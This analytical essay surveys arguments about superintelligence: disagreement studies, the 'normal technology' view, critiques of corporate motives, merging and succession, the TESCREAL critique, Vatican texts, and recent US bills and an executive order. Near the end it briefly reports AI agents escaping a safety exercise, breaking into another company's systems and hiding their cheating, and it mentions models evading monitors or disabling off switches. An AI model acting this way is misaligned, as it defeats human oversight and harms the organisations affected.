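Each side in the public dispute tended to suspect the other of caring about the wrong people. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where opposing arguments diverge. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and executives. Several language models broke the guests' remarks into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and searched for incompatible premises. Two people checked the arguments extracted for thirty speakers.

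On existential risk, causal claims made up about 40 per cent of the root disagreements (those that did not depend on any other), forecasts 26 per cent, and values only 11 per cent. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects machines to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up. Yampolskiy expects them to keep modifying themselves, and thinks there might be no second chance if control fails. Unlike a dispute about values, this one could shift with evidence about the pace of AI progress. The share for values may be somewhat too low, because speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise and the models had to infer them.

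Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, which people already use, though the sample on this topic was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but thought real human contact was better. Their disagreement suggests that present harms are not always concrete and can raise philosophical questions, as superintelligence does.

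Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about the same risk, whereas Gebru and the organisers of the extinction statement disagree about which risk should come first. Values may well play a larger part in their dispute, because two people could both put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and still disagree about how to weigh that against a wrongful arrest today.

### Money and lawmakers' time

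None of these three studies followed a grant, a bill or a lobbying campaign, so three of the four versions of the argument remain largely untested. Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because they would not show what would have happened without the talk of superintelligence. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on present harms. After the extinction statement, it doubles its budget and divides the money equally between present harms and superintelligence. The share for present harms falls from 80 to 50 per cent, but the amount rises from $8 million to $10 million. If fear of extinction brought in the new money, research on present harms gained $2 million. If the foundation would have doubled its budget anyway and kept the old proportions, that research received $6 million less than it otherwise would have.

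Distraction is more plausible in regulation than in research, at least in principle, because lawmakers' time is harder to expand than a foundation's budget. A parliamentary session has a limited number of days. A reasonable test would be to compare the AI bills legislators took up before and after spring 2023, and ask the people involved why other bills failed.

### The case for treating AI as normal

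Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made a stronger case for leaving superintelligence out of policy, one that does not depend on the claim that talk of it distracts from present harms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the two Princeton computer scientists argued that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world, and not like a new species. They offered this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

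The prediction depends on separating three stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Then people and organisations adopt the products and slowly rearrange their work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast while the others lag behind. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their factories to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk, Narayanan added that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

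Narayanan and Kapoor thought the usual concept of superintelligence was incoherent. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans owe their power mostly to technology, which includes AI, so it makes little sense to compare a machine with people who have no tools. They also made a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

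They recommended policies that build resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks whatever their source. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, restricting advanced models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

This is a better argument than the White House committee had in 2016, because it counts the harm of acting on fears that prove groundless. The invented licence, with its cost of 10 and possible benefit of 500, was worth having if there was more than a 2 per cent chance that fears of superintelligence are justified. If the licence also does damage worth 50 when they are groundless, the chance has to be above about 11 per cent. The argument does not justify leaving AI unregulated, though. A review in the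 online law journal Jotwell points out that it does not extend to laws about existing harms, such as deepfakes.

The blogger oliviahelens accepts much of this in the best reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agreeing that Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035 and that their policy conclusions might be correct for other reasons. But Narayanan and Kapoor also infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, and the essay points out that a gradual beginning does not establish this.

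Adoption is slow in hospitals and factories, but an AI company that builds a better model can use it almost at once to help develop the next one, which was not possible with electric motors. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of certain research tasks without help. Slow adoption elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies, where a superintelligence would most likely appear. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a brilliant model in a laboratory has little power until somebody gives it some. That is true, but it makes the decision to give it power very important, and people would want to understand the model before they made that decision.

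Price's rule also applies to both sides. A small group that used AI safety to justify controlling the technology might keep control for a very long time, so this danger too deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to ask for caution about drastic measures. They are less convincing when they suggest doing without the concept, because a government deciding on the licence has to judge whether the chance is closer to 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

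### Whose interests the story serves

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made the fullest argument that talk of superintelligence serves company interests. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argued that when executives warn that the machine they are building could destroy humanity, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, a role that requires enormous investment and little outside interference. Meanwhile, he argued, the public loses sight of the warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm dictates.

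O'Sullivan's best example is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concluded that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with money. The episode shows how weak the board's control was, but it does not show that the executives had made up the danger, since a chief executive may profit from a warning that is true.

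Self-interest also does not reliably predict who gave the warnings. Meta competes with OpenAI for the same investors, yet its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. The pause letter called for OpenAI to stop the work that made it valuable. A suspicious reader could still find a motive for the letter. Elon Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation had given the letter's organisers about $4.2 million in 2021. But few AI companies would profit from the ban on superintelligence that campaigners called for in October 2025.

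O'Sullivan also claimed that political energy had gone to speculative future systems, citing American, British and European policy. Britain is his strongest case, because its government set up a taskforce mainly for extreme risks. In America, President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, but President Trump revoked the whole order, including its civil rights provisions, in January 2025. Europe's AI Act covers hiring software as well as the most capable models. These cases show governments paying more attention to future systems, but not that workers or job applicants lost protection as a result.

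His point about inevitability is more persuasive. When executives say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, they present their own decisions as beyond anyone's control, and listeners "stop asking whether it should be built". Fisher and Severini similarly found that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. O'Sullivan added that since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record was a fair reason for doubt, but it is a weaker one now that machines do much of the work of AI research.

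The remedy for false inevitability is to treat superintelligence as something people can decide against, and they need the concept to do that.

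## Merging with machines or being replaced by them, 2019 to 2026

Several people building AI doubt that anyone will manage to decide against building superintelligence. Some of them have proposed merging with it instead, by linking human brains to machines so closely that people grow more capable as the machines do. Earlier transhumanists such as the Extropians also hoped to enhance people, but their reason was that life beyond human limits would be better. The new argument is that people who stay as they are will be left behind.

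### The case for merging

Altman argued for a merger in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He thought that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so merging was probably the best outcome available. He also thought the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and when. Musk took up the idea in July 2019, when he presented the work of Neuralink, the brain-implant company he had co-founded. He said that even a well-behaved AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection between brain and machine would give them the option of merging with it. He was mainly worried about output, because people take in words and pictures fairly quickly but can express their thoughts only by talking, typing or pointing.

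Kurzweil set out a timetable for merging with machines in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and expected microscopic robots to start linking the brain's outer layers to remote computers in the 2030s. Kurzweil, who advises the brain-interface company Subsense, described the merger more loosely in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He argued that people have already put language into a machine, and that this is a way of "expanding who we are".

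The implants that people have today are medical devices. They let paralysed patients move a cursor, type, or speak through a computer. In 2025 a team at Stanford also decoded sentences that patients only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. These devices restore some of what illness or injury took away, and were not designed to make healthy people think better. The moral questions they raise are mostly practical. For example, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 blind people had retinal implants whose manufacturer had stopped supporting them, a moral problem that can be recognised without a theory of posthumanity.

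Better implants might not be enough for people to keep pace with machines either. Suppose a machine can make a certain decision in one second. A person working with it spends 20 seconds reading and typing and another 10 thinking, so the pair takes 31 seconds. A perfect link would eliminate the reading and typing and cut the total to 11 seconds, still eleven times as long as the machine alone. To go faster, the pair has to shorten the thinking, either by leaving the decision to the machine or by replacing the part of the brain that makes it. Similarly, in chess, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but the programs improved until the human partner added very little.

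A supporter can reasonably answer that merged people would not have to match the machine's speed, because they could set its goals and approve important decisions. But people could supervise a machine this way without surgery. The argument that people must merge to keep pace is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a modest merger would leave them behind and one that kept up would have to replace much of the brain.

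### Whether the person would survive

In her 2019 book, *Artificial You*, and in later articles, the American philosopher Susan Schneider raised two doubts about merging with machines. The first is that microchips might not be able to support consciousness. The second is that, even if they could, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", as she puts it in a passage that Fortune reprints. People who enhanced themselves might end their own lives without knowing it.

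The last part makes the objection unusually hard to test. Whoever woke up after the operation would remember having been the patient and would sincerely report that it had gone well, even if they were a new person with the patient's memories. No number of such reports could therefore show that the procedure was safe in Schneider's sense.

Philosophers often approach this problem by imagining gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a woman's neurons with chips that do exactly the same job. She stays awake, talks normally and notices nothing. After 100 months, her brain contains no living neurons. Engineers then begin to upgrade the chips.

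The psychological continuity theory, which goes back to John Locke and was developed by Derek Parfit in the 1980s, holds that a later person is the same as an earlier one if an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them. On this theory, the woman clearly survives the replacement, because it changes nothing in her mind. Whether she survives the upgrades is less clear. Suppose each year's upgrade preserves 90 per cent of her remaining psychological connections to the original woman. After ten years about 35 per cent are left, and after fifty years about half of 1 per cent. Each year is firmly connected to the one before, so the theory implies that she is still there, although she and the being at the end have almost nothing in common.

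Schneider could say that this is the wrong answer. A defender of the theory could reply that ordinary life brings similar changes. A woman of seventy remembers almost nothing of being four and wants different things, yet nobody thinks the child died. If a person's upgrades are slow, and she understands and welcomes each one, they look more like growing up than dying.

This is a good reply, but copying causes trouble for it. If the engineers had secretly built a second brain with the same pattern, both women would be continuous with the original, but they could not both be her. Defenders of the theory can add a rule that a person survives only if there is no rival, but it seems strange that someone's survival should depend on what is happening in another laboratory. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connection, which comes in degrees, rather than identity. That avoids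 the puzzle, but on this view Schneider is still partly right, since the woman would lose what matters to her gradually instead of all at once.

On the bodily continuity theory, a person is a living human organism, so the woman is in danger much earlier. By the end of the 100 months she has no living brain and has probably died, although nobody could name the month. A defender of the merger can reply that bodies replace material all the time, and that someone with an artificial hip is still the same person. The comparison is imperfect, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, and a chip does not grow or heal as living tissue does. A better reply is that the merger could leave the brain in place and add devices to it. If a person is an organism, no change of memory or character, however drastic, can end her life while the organism lives.

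The two theories therefore warn against different operations:

| Operation | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips replace every neuron, and thoughts stay the same | she survives | she probably dies |
| Devices added to a living brain suddenly change her memories and character | she may not survive | she survives |
| Devices added to a living brain change her slowly | she survives | she survives |

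Someone who doesn't know which theory is true has good reason to add enhancements slowly and replace nothing. This kind of enhancement is the least likely to keep up with a machine that improves every few months, which is a problem for Musk's argument. Schneider's objection counts against the extreme changes that keeping pace would require, but not against a memory drug or a speech implant.

### Enhancement and succession

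Kurzweil's remark about expanding who we are raises another problem. If any machine that people build counts as an extension of humanity, then people merge with AI simply by creating it, even if it has no connection to their brains. They would still have merged with it if it later took over and everyone died, so a definition this broad can't help anyone choose between merging with machines and being replaced by them.

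The two views need separate names. Enhancement means that existing people become more capable. Succession is the view that machine minds may rightly replace us. Moravec came close to it in 1994 when he said that robots would leave people behind like a spent rocket stage. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has defended a more careful version, which he calls AI succession:

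1. No single authority speaks for humanity and decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it, and that we can choose to regard these successors as our offspring and take pride in them. Each of his premises is open to dispute. The last is doubtful even among people, since the cleverest are rarely the most powerful. The premises also support only a prediction, not a judgment about what would be good. Even if we were sure that these successors would take over, we would still have every reason to ask whether they would look after what they inherit, or us.

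Arguments that succession would be right, and not merely likely, usually start from impartiality. If a machine could have richer experiences than any human, preferring humans for being human may look like prejudice. In a December 2026 interview for Tablet magazine, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated, Musk recalled that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for taking the human side. Musk said their disagreement led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

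One reply is that a successor might have no experiences at all. Among the views Fortune collected, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, states flatly that AI systems do not feel or suffer, while Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously before long. If Suleyman's claim also held for the systems that eventually took over, they could fill the galaxy with activity that mattered to no one. Nobody knows how to settle whether an AI is conscious, so replacing humanity would risk everything of value on a guess that its successors were.

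The charge of speciesism also fails even if the machines are conscious. People who are already alive have a claim not to be killed or deprived of their future, whether or not they are more valuable than their replacements. A hospital may not kill a healthy patient to make room for a more gifted one. Conscious machines could make the same claim once they existed, so the principle doesn't favour one species.

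Classic transhumanism does not imply that machines should replace people. Bostrom wanted each person to be free to accept or refuse enhancement, a choice that people who are replaced do not have. The Transhumanist Declaration also treated extinction as something to prevent. More's 1990 definition is easier to reconcile with replacement, because it refers to the evolution of intelligent life rather than of people. But a transhumanist who hopes to live for three hundred years has a stronger motive than most people to oppose a successor that would end that life early.

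### Musk's bootloader

Musk brought the idea of succession to its widest audience with a metaphor from computing. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 Musk hoped humanity was not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without expressing regret. Altman had used the same phrase in "The Merge", which presented merging with machines as a way for people to avoid being a bootloader.

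Arena Magazine traces Musk's worry about AI to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Musk said that colonies on Mars would protect humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He had once feared that fate, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his old warning. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected some of the fierce reaction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that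 people were building a successor species.

Musk's other remarks that autumn do not support the harshest reading, that he wants people gone. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October and translated by Huxiu, he said that AI might still threaten human existence, and that he had joined in because no individual could stop the race. In the December interview he again said that humans might be a boot program, but he sided with them and hoped that a superintelligence would protect them. The problem is that a galaxy full of machines with no living humans would meet the success condition he proposed.

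Besides merging with machines or being wiped out by them, people might survive but no longer decide anything. Musk told Isaacson that keeping humans in control of something far more intelligent was not feasible, and that it would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He hoped to make this more likely by building curiosity and a love of truth into AI, so that it would find human civilisation worth preserving. The comparison is less comforting than he seems to think, because chimpanzees are endangered despite the reserves, and scientists' curiosity did not stop them from keeping many chimpanzees in laboratory cages for decades.

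Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist who became a sharp critic of the movement, objected that supporters of a world run by AI have not thought about how people would get there. Torres's main example is *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humans willingly hand power to trustworthy machines. Torres argued that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want this and that many might resist. Torres cited no survey for this claim, and some people might change their minds if the machines governed well. But the objection holds even if fewer people are opposed, because handing over power on behalf of everyone requires some form of consent, and a technology company has no way to obtain it.

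### The TESCREAL critique

Torres had already made a much broader argument with Timnit Gebru, a critic of the 2023 pause letter. "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the online journal First Monday in 2024, treats seven movements as a family. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to the spread of mind through space. The Rationalists are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

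Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. They answered, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the moral outlook behind much of this work is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They concluded that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes are still common among people building AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and societies tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second relies on new technologies such as genetic engineering, and its supporters usually leave the decision to individuals.

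Besides Huxley's membership of both camps, Bostrom's writing offers some evidence for continuity. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic worry that less gifted people have more children, though he expected genetic technology to make the problem irrelevant. In 1996 he had sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023. There is also evidence that the movements influenced AI companies. DeepMind's founders, for example, approached Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start.

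This evidence supports only a limited conclusion. The worst feature of the first wave was forced sterilisation by officials, and the World Transhumanist Association rejected both coercion and racial supremacy. To show that voluntary enhancement has inherited the fault, a critic has to identify something the two share besides the wish to improve people. The most plausible candidate is ranking people by intelligence, which Gebru and Torres are right to distrust. Someone who thinks greater intelligence makes a life worth more will find it easier to accept machines replacing humans, and may also care less about how an automated system treats disabled people.

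Treating the seven movements as one bundle also obscures their supporters' different aims. Some effective altruists mainly buy mosquito nets, and a transhumanist who wants to slow ageing may have no interest in AGI. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the argument, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. This caveat makes the critique fairer but harder to test, since an engineer who has never heard of cosmism is probably working on AGI for the salary or the intellectual challenge. Gebru and Torres could answer that founders and funders set the goals and engineers follow them.

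*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It argues that when they accuse the movements of expecting an end of history, they are repeating theological and ideological debates from the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this is correct, it doesn't refute their criticism, just as Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't refute transhumanism, because an argument doesn't become false when somebody disreputable or old-fashioned has made an earlier version of it.

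The paper's most useful argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry. In a passage that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argued that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. An engineer can load a bridge beyond the heaviest traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a machine meant to do any task. Testers can still usefully check for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps with weapons or evades its monitors, but passing those checks doesn't establish that the system is safe for uses nobody thought of. This objection comes from practical AI ethics, and it gets stronger as machines become more general.

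### The Vatican's objections

Catholic critics object to the view of the human being they find behind both enhancement and succession. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on AI from two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, and was approved by Pope Francis. It describes transhumanists as people who expect technology to overcome biological limits, and posthumanists as people who think it will change humans until they are no longer truly human. The note says both views treat the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part of the person's identity". It contrasts them with the Church's teaching that a person is "an inseparable unity of body and soul".

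The charge of contempt for the body fits Bernal's brains in machinery and anyone who hopes to live as software. It fits life extension badly, because someone who wants a healthy body at 120 is unlikely to despise bodies. The Church supports medicine that removes similar physical obstacles, so a transhumanist can ask why slowing ageing should show contempt for the body when curing arthritis does not. Where the note does apply, it has a secular counterpart in the bodily continuity theory, which also implies that a file of someone's memories could not be that person. The agreement is only partial, because Catholic teaching adds a soul that outlives the body.

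The dicasteries also warned against looking for meaning in AI as something greater than humanity. They called this idolatry and said that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself". This is a perceptive description of people who would be proud to have served as a bootloader for superintelligence. It doesn't apply to people who expect superintelligence and fear it, because they can think someone might build such a machine without putting their faith in it.

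A longer text, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), followed from the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican. It separates the two movements more carefully than the earlier note did. It calls transhumanism "distinctly anthropocentric" because its supporters want human beings to flourish beyond their present limits. Posthumanism in the strict sense rejects that emphasis, questions whether there is a human form worth preserving, and blurs the boundary between people and machines. Posthumanism differs from succession, because someone can welcome hybrids without wanting humans to disappear. Still, the contrast between transhumanism and posthumanism supports the point that enhancement and replacement rest on different values.

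The Commission also criticises transhumanism, calling its hope for an endless earthly life "both naive and arrogant" and its view of technological progress uncritical. That is reasonable about Kurzweil but not about Bostrom, who wrote a book on how superintelligence could go wrong. The theologians have a better argument when they object that transhumanists think mainly of individual well-being, while markets and profit decide who benefits, and people with few opportunities end up with even less freedom. Hughes and the social-democratic transhumanists had the same worry and proposed public provision, which meets the objection only if the state is willing to pay for it.

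Policy cannot settle the underlying disagreement. The Commission holds that human dignity is a gift that people neither constructed nor acquired, and it goes further than Sandel's argument about giftedness by naming a giver. It does not conclude that people must accept every limitation, and it warns against both resignation and blind reliance on technology. Pope Leo XIV, who approved the study's publication, made protecting the human person in the age of AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. An encyclical carries much more authority in the Church than a commission's study.

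The theologians reject succession outright. They write that the tension between human finitude and the longing for something infinite cannot be resolved by "any form of substitution or suppression of the human". Their reasons come from Christian doctrine and will not persuade an atheist. But an atheist can reject succession just as firmly, because it would replace living people who have not consented to it.

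## How the words entered official use, 2023 to 2026

If people ever accept or refuse minds that surpass their own, they will mostly have to do so through their governments. In 2016 the White House advised that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on policy. In 2026 it told federal agencies to use the word "superintelligence" for every AI system they wrote about. Officials could follow either instruction without deciding whether such minds should exist, but by 2026 a few members of Congress had tried to answer that question in law.

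### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as wartime codebreakers. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and gave "unintended issues of control" as one possible cause. People who fear superintelligence have a similar concern, but the words superintelligence, AGI and singularity do not appear in the declaration.

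The governments wrote about "frontier" AI instead, mainly meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Unlike Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, this one compares machines with other machines rather than with people. Officials can apply it by looking at test results, and 28 governments could accept it without agreeing on what intelligence is. But the standard changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 is ordinary now, and the newest model is always at the frontier, even if it is barely better than the last. The term helps inspectors choose which models to examine first, but it does not help them decide how capable a model would have to be before people lost control of it.

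The declaration also covered fairness, bias and privacy, so its signatories did not have to choose between present harms and future ones.

Official interest in safety then weakened. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. America and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, AI companies were adopting the word "superintelligence", which governments had avoided. Meta created a division called Superintelligence Labs that June, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

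### A call for prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is nearly Bostrom's definition.

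The 2023 pause letter set GPT-4 as its limit and six months as its period. The Statement has neither, so a company could respect it for years while getting steadily closer to what it prohibits. It is also unclear how scientists would reach a consensus, because they can test weaker systems, but the most direct evidence about a superintelligence would come from building one. A supporter can answer that this difficulty is a reason to keep the ban, since anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it is safe.

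Public buy-in is a different kind of condition, because the public could refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it would be safe.

The demand appeared in a draft law within about five months. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against AI's dangers. A draft by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), the office that helps senators write bills, quoted both the Statement and the pause letter in its findings, the section that sets out the facts justifying a bill.

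### Definitions in Congress

Congress had a definition of superintelligence even before the Statement appeared. On 29 September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They defined "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

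- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It might be able to modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

A machine that only matched people could meet the second condition, so Hawley and Blumenthal describe something closer to a dangerous AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. But their definition is narrower than Bostrom's in another respect, because a machine that was far cleverer than anyone but only answered questions would fail the first condition, and a machine that could not escape control would fail the third. Their wording therefore makes any artificial superintelligence unsafe by definition.

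Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing rather than a ban. Their bill would make developers submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The department would advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence and suggest what to do if that seemed likely, including "potential nationalization". It would also collect evidence about the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, so the bill covers present harms as well as future ones.

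Some of its other terms are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its operators' instructions. That would cover both a shop's chatbot that offered an unauthorised refund and a machine that disabled its own off switch.

A year later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed to ban superintelligence altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September 2026, covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which would include AGI and perhaps some existing models. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so systems that only match it are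 no longer included.

The new wording still doesn't specify which people a machine must outperform. Suppose a model outperforms the median adult at 60 out of 100 representative tasks, and the best human at five. It exceeds human performance in most tasks if "human" means the median adult, but not if it means the best human. The ban might therefore already apply to products that millions of people use, or it might apply to nothing yet, depending on the definition. The ambiguity matters because the bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to follow.

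A system would also count as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A machine that was exceptionally good at designing viruses and getting people to make them might be able to do that, even if it was very bad at most other things. This criterion therefore defines danger rather than intelligence. Danger may be the better target for a law, but "superintelligence" is then a misleading name for it.

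The sponsors also want to act before a system becomes superintelligent. Casar emphasised a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. AI systems have already tried to deceive humans. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If regulators interpreted "deceive" broadly, they could ban models that are far from superintelligent.

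A separate pause would apply immediately to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is about the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered by the pause but not by Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

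According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican Congress. Other legislators address powerful AI without relying on the word "superintelligence". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* begins with frontier models and catastrophic risk, much as the diplomats at Bletchley did.

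### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban and a year after Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A week before signing it, he told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, pointed out that he was rebranding AI with a term that already had a specialist meaning.

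The order tells executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. It is not retroactive, so existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order does not bind Congress, the courts, the states or private companies.

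The order also keeps the legal definition of AI, using "Super Intelligence" to mean what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that companies may now see "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes and contracts, and can't assume that the two terms always cover the same systems.

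The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the current definition of AI. No new definition seems to have been public by early December, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek on 6 December, still gave the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. Any proposal would change the statutes only if Congress passed it, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a model at or near the "high bar of super intelligence".

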